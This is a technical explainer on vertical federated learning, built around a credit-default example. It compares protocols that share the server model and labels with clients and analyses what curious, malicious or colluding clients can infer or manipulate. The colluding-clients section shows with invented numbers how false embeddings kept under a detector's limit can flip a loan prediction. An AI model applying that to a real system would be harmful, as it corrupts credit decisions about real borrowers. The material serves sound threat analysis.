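# Colluding and malicious clients in relaxed vertical federated learning

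## How vertical federated learning works

Vertical federated learning (VFL) trains one machine-learning model across several organisations that hold different information about the same people. Each organisation keeps its raw records and runs part of the model on them. A server combines the outputs of those parts into a prediction.

Suppose that a bank, a hospital, an insurer and a retailer serve many of the same people, and a credit agency wants to predict which of them will default on a loan within a year. If the four organisations combined their records in one table, it would have a row for each person and columns for the bank's transactions, the hospital's diagnoses, the insurer's accident claims and the retailer's purchases. *PBM-VFL* (Tran, Castiglia and colleagues, 2025) motivates its algorithm with nearly the same case: a bank, a hospital and an insurer that jointly predict credit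 scores.

The four organisations that hold the columns are the clients. The credit agency runs the server and holds the labels, which are the true outcomes for past borrowers (1 for default, 0 for no default). These names vary a lot between papers. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) calls the label holder the active party and the others passive parties. In many systems the label holder also contributes columns, which makes it both a client and the server. The agency in this example has labels but no columns, so the two roles are separate.

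Vertical federated learning (VFL) is named for the lines that would run down the data table to divide it among its owners, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in a series of posts written with a UK government unit. In horizontal federated learning, the lines run across the table, so each client has all the columns for its own people. In the usual horizontal algorithm, the server sends the whole current model to every client in every round, as the first part of NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes. In standard VFL, a client has only its own part of the model and never receives the rest.

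The four organisations also cannot each train a model alone and merge the results afterwards. NIST's *Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes this as the main difference from horizontal federated learning, where every participant has a complete but smaller dataset. The retailer has no labels and only a few features for each person, so it cannot compute the joint prediction or its error by itself. The parties therefore have to cooperate on every training step.

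It is unclear how much VFL is used outside research. Liu and colleagues reported in a 2022 survey that commercial projects had grown significantly. They gave the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that worked with an invoice agency to build risk models for business customers. Three of them worked at WeBank. Wu, Qin and colleagues write in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) that very few VFL systems have reached real-world use.

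### Aligning the samples

Before training, the parties must find the people they have in common and put their records in the same order, so that row 17 is the same person at the bank, the hospital, the insurer, the retailer and the agency. This step is called sample alignment or entity alignment. The parties usually use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals which identifiers appear on everyone's list and nothing about the others.

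Alignment itself reveals information, because the retailer learns that every customer left in the table has also been a patient at the hospital. Some versions of private set intersection reveal only the number of matches, but the second part of NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* notes that federated training often needs the matching rows and so has to use a version that reveals more. Liu and colleagues mention one method that hides membership by training on the union of everyone's identifiers and filling the gaps with synthetic data. This method requires extra computation and works only for yes-or-no problems in which one answer is much rarer than the other.

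Exact alignment may also be rarer than the experiments in this field suggest. Wu and colleagues sampled 1,000 databases from a public corpus derived from Wikidata, treated each one as a party, and compared them pairwise. Among the pairs linked by some chain of shared columns, 0.2% matched record for record, 3.5% matched in part, 70.9% had columns in common but no identical records, and 25.4% had no column in common. These tables are small, averaging 118 rows, and they are not customer files, so the figures are weak evidence about a bank and an insurer that both store phone numbers. Wu and colleagues also cite applications that match people by phone number. Still, most VFL frameworks assume that records match one for one, as does the example of the four clients.

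### The model and its loss

Each client $k$ has a local model $h_k$, typically a neural network, with parameters $\theta_k$. The model turns the client's features for person $i$, written $x_k^i$, into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers usually much shorter than the raw record. Clients can use different kinds of models, so the hospital might run an image network on scans while the bank runs a sequence model on transactions.

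The server model, with parameters $\theta_0$, takes the four embeddings and outputs a prediction, in this case a probability of default. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far that prediction lies from the label $y^i$. In the notation of Castiglia, Wang and Patterson (2022), in *Flexible Vertical Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Parties*, lightly adapted, the parties together try to minimise the average loss over all $N$ people:

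$$F(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_4)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\theta_0;\;h_1(\theta_1;x_1^i),\,h_2(\theta_2;x_2^i),\,h_3(\theta_3;x_3^i),\,h_4(\theta_4;x_4^i);\;y^i\big)$$

The raw features enter this formula only through the embeddings, so anyone who has the server model, the four embeddings and the label can compute the loss for a person without seeing any of that person's raw features. This lets the server do its work, but it also makes it important who else has access to the model, embeddings and label.

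There are two common ways to feed the embeddings into the server model. In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, by Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, the server concatenates them end to end into one long vector, so each client has a fixed stretch of the model's input, called its block. In Tran and colleagues' system, the server adds the embeddings together, so they must all have the same length and no client has its own block. The server model can be a trainable network or, in simpler systems, a fixed function such as a sigmoid, which maps a sum to a number between 0 and 1.

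### One training step

Training relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a vector is the list of partial derivatives, one for each number in the vector. It points in the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, so the parties repeatedly move their parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

The general procedure in the survey by Liu and colleagues runs as follows for neural networks:

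1. The parties pick a mini-batch, a small random set of people. They can do this by drawing from a shared random seed.
2. Each client runs its local model on its own rows for those people and sends the resulting embeddings to the server.
3. The server computes the predictions and the loss, and updates its own parameters $\theta_0$.
4. For each client $k$ the server computes $\partial \ell/\partial h_k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that client's embedding, and sends it back to that client.
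5. Each client works out the gradient for its local model and updates $\theta_k$.

The last step is possible because the chain rule splits the work in two:

$$\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k}\cdot\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial \theta_k},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\eta_k\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell$$

The first factor needs the label and the server model, and the server has both. The second needs only the client's features and the client's local model. Neither side has to show the other its half of the ingredients. (The symbol $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, the size of the step; for a mini-batch, the client averages the gradient over the people in it.)

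As an example with invented numbers, suppose every embedding has two entries and the server uses a very simple model, which multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a sigmoid. For one borrower, the hospital sends the embedding $(0.4,\,0.9)$. The server's weights for the hospital's block are $(0.5,\,-1.0)$, so the hospital contributes $0.2-0.9=-0.7$ to the total. If the bank's block contributes $0.3$, the insurer's $-0.2$ and the retailer's $-0.25$, the total is $-0.85$. The sigmoid of $-0.85$ is about $0.30$, so the model predicts about a 30% chance of default.

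This borrower defaulted, so the label is 1. For this server model and cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no problems, the gradient with respect to a client's embedding is the prediction minus the label, times the weights on that client's block. The server sends the hospital $(0.30-1)\times(0.5,\,-1.0)=(-0.35,\,0.70)$. The hospital then adjusts its local model to slightly raise the first entry and lower the second for people like this one. Both changes push the prediction up, towards the label. The other three clients receive their own pairs of numbers and use them to update their local models.

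A realistic server model has hidden layers, so its gradient has a more complicated form. The gradient still depends on the server model, the label and, through the prediction, every other party's embeddings. The hospital receives only the resulting gradient and doesn't see any of these separately.

Each step requires a round trip between the server and every client, which is slow when the parties are companies in different places. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for clients to make several updates per exchange. Some of the resulting protocols, including one by Castiglia, Wang and Patterson, do this by relaxing the usual secrecy.

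### One joint prediction

When training ends, no party has the complete model. The agency has the server model, each client has its own local model, and a prediction requires all five models.

When a new applicant asks for a loan, the agency passes the applicant's identifier to the four clients. Each client looks up its row, runs its local model and sends one embedding to the server, whose model combines the four embeddings into a prediction. If the four blocks contribute $0.9$, $0.4$, $-0.2$ and $0.1$, the total is $1.2$ and the predicted chance of default is about 77%. With a cut-off at one half, the model predicts default. There is no label yet, so the server computes no loss and sends no gradients back.

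The agency thus depends on its clients for as long as it uses the model. If the retailer's systems are down, a quarter of the server model's input is missing. Liu and colleagues treat this as a limitation and review methods that train a substitute model the label holder can run alone. These methods generally require an additional training stage.

### What each party sees

In the protocol just described, the hospital sees its own columns and local model, the embeddings it sends, the gradients it gets back for them, and the list of matched people. It does not see the server model, the labels, or any other client's features, local model or embeddings. The same goes for the bank, the insurer and the retailer. The agency may return the final prediction to the clients or keep it, depending on the application.

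The server sees far more. It has the labels and the server model, and it receives every client's embedding for every person in every batch, as plain numbers. It does not have the raw features or the local models.

Liu and colleagues call this arrangement the basic protocol, or P-1. They reserve "standard protocol" for P-2, a stricter version that also protects the embeddings and gradients in transit between the parties. Here "standard" means P-1, which Jin and colleagues also take as their starting point. Liu and colleagues' survey cites a proof that under P-1 nobody can recover a client's features exactly without prior knowledge about the data. This guarantee is limited, because an approximate reconstruction can still do a lot of harm, and a credit agency usually does know something about borrowers. The gradients can also leak the labels, since every gradient depends on a label. Researchers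 have built attacks on both features and labels, and Jin and colleagues say that plain training protects neither the inputs nor the outputs.

### The privacy techniques

Designers who want more than this draw on four techniques, often in combination.

Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone must hold the secret key that decrypts the result, and in the simplest arrangement this must be an extra participant who will not collude with the server.

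Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of the clients' contributions to the server but hides the individual ones. In the version Tran and colleagues use, each pair of clients shares secret random numbers and uses them to derive equal and opposite masks. These masks cancel when the server adds everything up.

In multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the output. Secure aggregation is the special case in which the function is a sum.

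Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise to a computation so that changing one protected piece of the data only slightly changes the probability of any result. That piece may be one person's record or, in Tran and colleagues' "feature privacy", everything one client contributed.

The cryptographic methods keep the inputs secret during a computation, but they don't limit what someone can infer from the result. DP limits this by adding noise, and more noise generally means better privacy but a less accurate model.

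Secure aggregation, MPC and noise are harder to use in VFL than in the horizontal setting. Secure aggregation works with a server model that takes the sum of the embeddings, but a model with a separate block for each client needs each embedding individually. Running the whole training process inside MPC would avoid that problem, but Jin and colleagues judge that it takes too much computation for deep networks. The parties also have to align their records before adding noise, because noisy records no longer match, according to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*.

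## What a relaxed protocol shares with clients

Some protocols give clients more information than the basic protocol, P-1, does, mostly to make training faster, whereas the techniques above all give the parties less. Liu and colleagues call these protocols relaxed because they drop a secrecy requirement of P-1. A relaxed protocol reveals the labels, the server model or the clients' local models to parties that could not see them under P-1.

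### The ladder from P-0 to P-4

Liu and colleagues sort VFL protocols into five levels. From P-2 upwards, each level keeps the protections of the one below and adds another.

| Level | Name | What a party can see of the others' information |
|---|---|---|
| P-0 | Relaxed | The labels, or the server model or other local models |
| P-1 | Basic | Embeddings and their gradients, as plain numbers |
| P-2 | Standard | Totals over a mini-batch, such as the gradient for the party's own local model |
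| P-3 | Enhanced | Nothing from training except the finished models |
| P-4 | Strict | Predictions only |

Under P-1, the hospital directly sees the gradient $(-0.35,\,0.70)$ that the agency sent it for one borrower. Under P-2, encryption hides this gradient, and the hospital sees only the gradient for its local model over the whole mini-batch. Under P-3, MPC can hide the mini-batch gradient too, so the hospital sees only its finished local model. P-4 protects even the finished models, for example by splitting them into secret shares. Liu and colleagues explain P-4 by the risk that a client uses its own trained model to infer other parties' information, and they add that the complex computation it needs limits how far it scales.

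P-0 comes in two forms. In P-0(y), every party has the labels, and the protocol aims to protect only the features. In P-0(g), the adversary has white-box knowledge of the server model or of other parties' local models. A protocol can reveal both the labels and a model. Liu and colleagues cite the training algorithms FDML, Compressed-VFL and Flex-VFL (Castiglia and colleagues' protocol for parties that work at different speeds) as examples of P-0(y). Their examples of P-0(g) are papers on attacks in which the attacker is assumed to know a model.

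### Compressed-VFL, line by line

Castiglia, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Compressed-VFL*, describe a protocol that does so. The server and all the clients start with a copy of the labels. Training runs in rounds, with one exchange of messages per round, and between exchanges each client updates its model $Q$ times on its own. With the four clients of the credit example, a round goes as follows:

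1. The parties draw a random mini-batch $B$ of people.
2. Each client $k$ runs its local model on its rows for those people, compresses the embeddings with a function $\mathcal{C}_k$, and sends them to the server.
3. The server compresses its own parameters and puts them in a bundle with everyone's embeddings:
$$\hat\Phi=\{\mathcal{C}_0(\theta_0),\;\mathcal{C}_1(h_1),\;\mathcal{C}_2(h_2),\;\mathcal{C}_3(h_3),\;\mathcal{C}_4(h_4)\}$$
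4. The server sends the whole bundle to every client.
5. Each client swaps its own compressed embeddings for the exact ones, runs the server model, computes the loss from the labels, and takes a gradient step on its local model. If $\hat\Phi_{-k}$ is the bundle without client $k$'s part, the step is
$$\theta_k\leftarrow\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_k}F_B\big(\hat\Phi_{-k},\,h_k(\theta_k);\,y_B\big)$$
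6. The client recomputes its embeddings with the updated model and repeats step 5 until it has taken $Q$ steps. Meanwhile the server takes $Q$ steps on $\theta_0$, using the embeddings it received at the start of the round.

Compression here means sending a rougher version of the numbers. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of a few levels (four levels with two bits per number). Vector quantisation rounds pairs of numbers to the nearest point on a hexagonal grid. Top-$k$ sparsification sends only the $k$ entries that seem to matter most and sets the rest to zero.

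Leaving compression aside, the hospital can now compute the gradient it previously had to wait for. It has the server's weights, the label, and the other clients' embeddings, so it can calculate that their three blocks add up to $-0.15$. Suppose its first local step changes the borrower's embedding from $(0.4,\,0.9)$ to $(0.5,\,0.7)$. The hospital's contribution rises from $-0.7$ to $-0.45$, the total becomes $-0.60$, and the predicted chance of default goes from 30% to about 35%. The new gradient is about $(-0.32,\,0.65)$, and the hospital can take its second step without sending any messages.

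The bank, the insurer and the retailer all change their models at the same time, so the figure of $-0.15$ goes out of date during the round. Castiglia and colleagues prove that training still converges, at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ total local steps, if the average compression error is also of that order. More local steps per round weaken the guarantee, because the compression error term in their bound grows with $Q^2$ and the largest step size the proof allows shrinks in proportion to $1/Q$.

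After one round, the hospital has the labels, a copy of the server model, and every client's embeddings for everyone in the mini-batch. Each round draws a new mini-batch, so over a long training run the hospital can collect the other clients' embeddings for nearly all the matched people. It never receives their raw features or local models. Its copy of the server model differs slightly from the server's own, because compression rounds the parameters and the server takes $Q$ more steps after the last exchange. But the copy has to be good enough to train on, so it would be unwise to rely on compression for secrecy. The algorithm covers only training. Whether clients also see one another's embeddings for a new loan applicant depends on how the parties deploy the model, which makes a large difference to an attacker.

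Compressed-VFL is therefore both a P-0(g) and a P-0(y) protocol. Liu and colleagues list it only under non-private labels, as they do Flex-VFL, which also shares the server model. A reader who used their survey to look for protocols with a white-box server model would find the attack papers but miss these two algorithms, which send the model to every client.

### Why anyone shares this much

Earlier VFL algorithms could either handle a server model of any design or let clients take several steps per exchange, but not both. Castiglia and colleagues say they send the server model to the clients to make both possible.

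When the server model is simple, a client can take several local steps with little shared information. In the credit example, the hospital needs the label, the weights on its own block and the single number $-0.15$, because the other clients affect the prediction only through their total. If the server model has hidden layers, the effect of the hospital's second entry might depend on the bank's first entry, so no single number can replace the other clients' embeddings. The hospital then has to rerun the whole server model each time its embedding changes, which requires the model and all of its inputs.

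*Communication-efficient Vertical Federated Learning via Compressed Error Feedback* (2024) presents EF-VFL, another algorithm with compressed embeddings, and a variant of it for private labels. The variant works with only one local update per exchange, because several updates would again require the clients to have the loss function and the server model.

### What compression saves and what sharing saves

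Sharing makes each exchange bigger, so any saving has to come from needing fewer exchanges. In the basic protocol, the server sends a client only the gradients for that client's own embeddings. In Compressed-VFL, before compression, a server with four clients and embeddings of equal length sends each client four times as many numbers, plus the server model.

The main result in *Compressed-VFL* is a cut of over 90% in communication, and it comes from compression alone. Castiglia and colleagues fixed $Q$ at 10, trained with and without compression, and measured how much data the parties sent before the model reached a target score. They used four clients throughout and averaged over five runs. The figures below are for vector quantisation at two bits per number:

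- On MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, each client had 19 of 76 features and the task was to predict death in hospital. The cost of reaching an F1 score of 0.4 fell from 3,830 MB to 236 MB. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and suits tasks in which one outcome is rare.)
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, each client had one quarter of every image. The cost of reaching 70% accuracy fell from 7.69 GB to 0.68 GB.
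- On ModelNet10, a set of 3D objects, each client had three of twelve camera views. The cost of reaching 75% accuracy fell from 9,605 MB to 593 MB.

The best accuracy dropped on the two image datasets, from 73.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 84.8% on ModelNet10. The choice of compressor also mattered, as scalar quantisation and top-$k$ sparsification at two bits never reached 70% on CIFAR-10.

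An appendix to the same paper makes it possible to separate the effect of local steps, though only on MIMIC-III. Castiglia and colleagues measured the data sent before the model reached an F1 score of 0.4:

| | 1 local step | 10 local steps | 25 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 4,518 MB | 3,777 MB | 1,537 MB |
| Vector quantisation, 3 bits | 433 MB | 330 MB | 125 MB |

When clients take only one local step, the protocol uses a different algorithm because sharing serves no purpose. The server sends each client its gradient, as in the basic protocol, so no client needs the server model, the labels or other clients' embeddings.

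Compression therefore reduces communication by about 90%, from 4,518 MB to 433 MB, without relaxing the protocol. Sharing the model and taking 10 local steps reduces the 433 MB by a further 24%, and taking 25 steps reduces it by 71%. The saving at 10 steps is somewhat uncertain because it is only 103 MB, while the one-step figure has a standard deviation of 80 MB over the five runs. The saving at 25 steps is much larger than this variation.

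The better argument for sharing is that it saves time. Castiglia and colleagues simulated training on MIMIC-III with 10 milliseconds of computation per step and different delays between the clients and the server, using compression in every case. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, which they take to represent parties across the globe, the model reached an F1 score of 0.45 in 13,259 seconds (over three and a half hours) with one local step per exchange and 798 seconds (about 13 minutes) with 25. With a round trip of one millisecond, as within a single computing cluster, the times were 695 and 445 seconds. A hospital and a bank would probably not give up secrecy to save a few hours once, but a speed-up of nearly 17 times would be more tempting for a model that takes weeks to train.

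Liu and colleagues describe one-shot methods, which also cut down on round trips but don't share the server model with clients. Each client learns to produce embeddings without labels and sends them once, and the label holder then trains the server model alone. The drawbacks they mention are that the label holder permanently keeps an embedding of every person and that learning without labels can take a lot of computation.

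### What the designers say about privacy

The privacy discussions in *Compressed-VFL* and the Flex-VFL paper are nearly the same. Both begin with known attacks that recover raw data from the gradients clients exchange in horizontal federated learning. Castiglia and colleagues argue that these attacks don't carry over, since clients send embeddings and can calculate gradients only for the server model and their own local models. They accept that an attacker might invert the embeddings to reconstruct a client's raw input, and they suggest homomorphic encryption or MPC to protect against this. *Compressed-VFL* also suggests secure aggregation if the server model takes the sum of the embeddings.

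Encryption and MPC are harder to add to the protocol than the discussion implies. In every local step, a client feeds the other clients' embeddings into the server model and differentiates the result. If the embeddings are encrypted, the clients have to do both computations on encrypted numbers or run them jointly under MPC. Castiglia and colleagues report no experiment with either approach.

Castiglia and colleagues say that labels may not need to be private in low-risk applications, such as predicting credit scores. Liu and colleagues treat nearly the same data as sensitive, listing individual loan default records alongside patients' diagnoses as labels that only authorised institutions may access. In the credit example, sharing the labels would tell the retailer which of its customers had defaulted on a loan, which seems a good reason to side with Liu and colleagues. For private labels,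 Castiglia and colleagues point to an earlier method that lets clients compute gradients without seeing the labels, but they note that it works only for some kinds of model. EF-VFL's restriction to one local update suggests that it is difficult to combine private labels, a server model of any design and several local updates.

Both discussions address who could read private data. They don't treat the clients' copy of the server model as a risk in itself, and they leave out what a client willing to send false embeddings could do with that copy.

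### Flex-VFL and earlier protocols

Flex-VFL shares the same information with clients as Compressed-VFL, but without compression. It also lets each client take as many local steps as it can within a time limit, whereas Compressed-VFL requires exactly $Q$ steps from each client, so the fast ones wait for the slowest. If the limit is 20 units of time, a client that needs 5 units per step takes four steps and a client that needs 10 takes two. Clients in Flex-VFL can also use different optimisation methods.

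Castiglia and colleagues tested Flex-VFL in simulations where the fastest party needed one unit of time per step. One baseline took a single step per exchange, so it had no real need for a shared model. On ModelNet40, with twelve clients and a round trip of 50 units, Flex-VFL reached the target accuracy in about 84,000 units and the baseline in about 481,000. With a round trip of one unit, Flex-VFL was still faster on ModelNet40, but the baseline was faster on the other two datasets. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs, the baseline needed 73,000 units and Flex-VFL needed 113,000. On MOSEI, a set of opinion videos, the baseline needed 5,200 and Flex-VFL needed 6,900. Parties with a fast connection may therefore gain nothing from sharing the server model.

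Sharing labels with all clients predates sharing the server model with them. *A Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Horizontally Partitioned Labels* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that early VFL research assumed all parties had the complete labels, so each could compute the loss and update its model locally. FDML, from 2019, is one of the algorithms it refers to. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, FDML combines the clients' outputs with a fixed function, so it had no trained server model to share. Later work gave the labels only to some of the parties or to the server.

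Xia and colleagues share the server model because no party has all the labels, rather than for speed. They consider hospitals that have each diagnosed only some of the patients. Every party with labels keeps a copy of the server model and collects the embeddings of all the other parties. It sends its gradients for the server model to a coordinator, which updates the model and returns it. Parties without labels receive only gradients. Only the label holders therefore have white-box knowledge of the server model, but here they are also clients with features of their own.

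### Whether the practice persists

Recent papers still describe this kind of sharing. *Multimodal Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of federated learning on mixed data such as text and images, includes a VFL procedure very close to Flex-VFL's. Clients upload their embeddings, and the server updates its model. The server then sends the new model and the complete set of embeddings back to the clients, which take a fixed number of local steps.

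*Optimizing Server Placement for Vertical Federated Learning in Dynamic Edge/Fog Networks* (Wang, Chiang and Poor, 2026) applies VFL to networks of devices that can join or fail during training, such as wildfire sensors and smart electricity meters. Every device has the labels, and in each round it trains for several steps against fixed embeddings from the other devices. When a device drops out permanently, the network keeps using its last embeddings. The paper is clear evidence that protocols still share labels and embeddings with clients in 2026. It is weaker evidence that they share the server model, because the overview of the method mentions synchronised embeddings but no copy of the model, although training for several local steps would normally require one.

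Other recent designs keep the server model on the server. In Jin and colleagues' system, the server runs the global model and one client has the labels. *BVFLMSP* (2026), a system for predicting patient survival, likewise keeps everything after the embeddings on the server and returns only gradients. In *Communication-Efficient and Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning with Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025), the server has the labels, and the clients exchange no data or model parameters with one another. These papers are too few to show how common each design is, but they do show that some designers still use relaxed sharing and others avoid it.

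## What white-box, malicious and colluding clients can know and do

A hospital that receives the server model and everyone's embeddings is meant to use them only for training. The attacks available to a dishonest hospital depend on what it knows, whether it departs from the protocol, how many clients collude with it, and whether it acts during training or prediction. These factors vary independently, so an attack that works for one adversary may be impossible for another.

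| | Possible answers | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Always the client's own features, local model and messages. Sometimes also the labels, the server model, other clients' embeddings or local models, or the defence | How much the attacker can infer, and how accurately it can calculate the effect of what it sends |
| Conduct | Honest-but-curious or malicious | Whether it can only infer private data or can also change predictions |
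| Number | One client, a coalition, or a coalition that includes the server | How many blocks it controls, and whose private data it can pool |
| Timing | Training, prediction or both | Whether it can corrupt the model itself or only single predictions |

Liu and colleagues call an attacker honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol but tries to learn others' private data, and malicious if it departs from the protocol. An honest-but-curious hospital can store every message and analyse it for years, but it can't change anyone's credit prediction because it sends the embeddings the protocol requires.

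A malicious hospital may target predictions or data. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists three things such an attacker can manipulate, which are its inputs and outputs, its learning algorithm, and the gradients it sends to others. In Compressed-VFL, clients send only embeddings, so any such manipulation reaches the other parties as a false embedding. The server can't determine whether the hospital made up the embedding, corrupted its local model or fed in a false medical record.

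Colluding clients need not be malicious in this sense. *Secure and Fast Asynchronous Vertical Federated Learning via Cascaded Hybrid Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses "honest-but-colluded" parties, who follow the protocol but pool what they know. A coalition's membership can be fixed or can change. In *Privet* (2023), a VFL system for decision tables, the attacker chooses up to $n-1$ of the $n$ participants before the run and keeps the same ones throughout. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose a new set of clients, up to a fixed size, for each batch of predictions. There are only six ways to choose two clients out of four, but with hundreds of clients the attacker can't try every combination.

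Yu and colleagues sort privacy attacks by whether they target another party's features, labels or model. They leave out membership inference, which tests whether a person was in the training data, because every party already learns that from alignment. In Compressed-VFL, clients don't need to steal the labels or the server model either. The remaining targets are the other clients' features and local models and, for a malicious client, the predictions.

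### Three meanings of "white-box"

A "white-box" attacker knows the inner workings of a model, but papers differ on which model. Liu and colleagues' category P-0(g) covers both the server model and other parties' local models, but when they discuss attacks that recover features, they use "white-box" only for knowledge of the victim's local model. *VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of VFL attacks and defences, likewise uses the term for access to the attacked party's model.

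With the server model and the bank's embedding for a borrower, the hospital can calculate how changing any entry in that embedding would affect the predicted chance of default, but it doesn't know which transactions produced the embedding. If it also had the bank's local model, it could search for transactions that would produce the same embedding. Compressed-VFL shares the server model but not the local models, so the hospital has the white-box access needed to attack predictions but not to recover the bank's features through this search.

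An attacker without the bank's local model might still be able to invert the bank's embeddings by querying the model. Castiglia and colleagues accept this risk, and the attack needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to run a model and see its output. But Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker in VFL can't choose the victim's inputs. The hospital can't ask the bank to embed the transactions of an invented customer, so its black-box access is more limited than the term usually implies.

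White-box can also mean knowing the defence. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a VFL system in which a detector rejects unusual embeddings. The attacker doesn't know what kind of detector the server uses and has to estimate its behaviour from which samples the server accepts. An attacker who knew the detector could check a false embedding against it before sending. The Compressed-VFL bundle contains no detector, so a server could share its model with every client and still keep its detector secret.

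### What a coalition knows

Let $X_k$ be client $k$'s features, $\theta_k$ its local model, and $M_k$ all the messages it has received, including any secret keys. The view of a coalition $C$ is the union of its members' views:

$$V_C=\bigcup_{k\in C}\{X_k,\;\theta_k,\;M_k\}$$

The coalition knows everything it can calculate from the union of its members' views, which may include facts that no member could work out alone. This combined view is the same whether two companies agreed to cooperate or one intruder controls them both.

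Suppose the hospital and the insurer collude in Compressed-VFL and want to learn about the bank and the retailer. The case that collusion adds little to their knowledge of the others' embeddings runs as follows:

1. In each round, the server sends every client the same bundle of compressed embeddings.
2. The hospital and the insurer therefore have identical copies of the bank's and the retailer's embeddings.
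3. Pooling two identical copies gives them no new information about those embeddings.

The argument still holds with compression, because two copies of the same rounded number are no more precise than one. It also applies to the server model, which is in the bundle, and to the labels, which every client has from the start. If the server sent different clients different embeddings, or rounded them differently for each client, step 2 would fail and colluding clients would gain from pooling.

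The hospital does gain the insurer's raw features and local model, which it couldn't get from the bundle. These may also help it infer more about the bank's data, even though it receives no additional embeddings. Yu and colleagues note that the parties' outputs describe the same people and can reveal relationships between the parties' private features. For example, if large accident claims tend to go with large bank withdrawals, the coalition can use the insurer's records to help interpret the bank's embeddings.

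Collusion also gives clients more control over the prediction. In the example of the new loan applicant, the four blocks add up to 1.2 and the model predicts a 77% chance of default. Suppose a change of more than 0.3 in any entry of an embedding would look suspicious, and every block has weights of the same size as the hospital's, 0.5 and 1.0. Each client can then lower the total by at most $0.3\times(0.5+1.0)=0.45$. One client can lower the prediction to about 68%, two to 57%, and three to 46%, which is below the cut-off, so the model no longer predicts default.

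This advantage depends on the limit, because a hospital that could send numbers of any size could push this simple model's total as low as it liked without help. In Yao and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may change each entry by at most a fraction $\beta$ of the range between the smallest and largest values in the embeddings it controls. This limit represents what a simple detector would let through.

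### When embeddings are secret

The argument above relies on the broadcast. With secure aggregation, each client would see only a total. Clients would then learn much more by colluding, because three of the four could subtract their own embeddings from the total to get the fourth client's. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) excludes from its threat model the case where the aggregator colludes with all but one client, on the grounds that no practical secure sum can protect the last one.

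*Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system in which members mask their gradients, and states that in a group of $m$ members, all $m-1$ others must collude to reconstruct one member's gradient. Each pair of members shares a mask, as in Tran and colleagues' secure aggregation, so if even one other member stays out of the coalition, the mask it shares with the target still hides the target's gradient. A smaller coalition may still learn something. For example, if two of four clients collude and know the total, they can subtract their own contributions to get the sum of the other two clients' contributions.

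In *Secure Bilevel Asynchronous Vertical Federated Learning with Backward Updating* (2021), a party adds a random number to the product of its weights and features. Colluding parties may be able to remove that number, which would reveal the product but not the weights or features separately.

Collusion thus adds more knowledge when each client learns less on its own. Secure aggregation is still no worse than a broadcast, because three clients must collude to get the bank's embedding, while in Compressed-VFL every client receives a compressed copy of it without colluding.

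### Training and prediction

The bundle covers only past borrowers. Clients don't train during prediction, so the agency has no technical reason to pass on their embeddings. The hospital may then have the server model but only its own quarter of the input.

The hospital can sometimes work out the other clients' combined contribution. In Yao and colleagues' setting, the server sends the predicted probabilities to all clients. If the agency did this with the simple server model, the hospital could infer from a prediction of 77% that the total is about 1.2. If its own block contributes 0.4, the other three must add up to 0.8, and the hospital can calculate how far it would need to change its block to reverse the prediction. If the agency returned only the predicted label, the hospital would learn only that the total is above zero. With hidden layers in the server model, many combinations of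 embeddings could produce the same probability, so the hospital couldn't identify the others' embeddings even from the exact probability.

Colluding clients therefore know more at prediction time than each would alone, even if the protocol broadcasts everything during training. For a new applicant, the hospital and the insurer each have a quarter of the server model's input, so together they have half.

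Colluding parties can also act at different times. In *SoK*, a study of collusion in machine learning generally, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish collusion among attackers at prediction time from collusion between an attacker who acts during training and one who acts later. In their framework, the earlier attacker might poison the training data so that the model memorises more, which makes it easier for the later one to extract private information. In a relaxed protocol, a client could help a later attacker simply by keeping a copy of the server model and passing it on.

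Papers sometimes define an attack's phase differently. In direct label inference, the attacker reads labels off the gradients that the server returns. Liu and colleagues list this as a training-phase attack, while Zou and colleagues class it as a prediction-time attack because the attacker runs it separately from the training procedure. The attacker still needs gradients from training, even if it analyses them later. For comparing attacks, it is more useful to know when the attacker receives its information and when it sends anything false.

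### Four attackers compared

In Compressed-VFL, a single curious client has white-box knowledge of the server model without being malicious or colluding. This client knows more about the bank's embeddings than the other three clients could learn by colluding under the standard protocol.

Two colluding clients under the standard protocol can pool their blocks, features, local models and gradients. They don't have white-box knowledge of the server model, but they may learn something about it. With the simple server model, both clients' gradients for a borrower contain the same multiplier (the prediction minus the label), so the clients can compare gradients to work out the relative sizes of the weights on both blocks. Wang and colleagues accept that colluding clients can combine their local models into a better basis for guessing labels. They argue that their protocol still protects the labels,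 because the server returns only loss values and gives clients no information about the task. Compressed-VFL lacks this defence because every client has the labels and the loss function.

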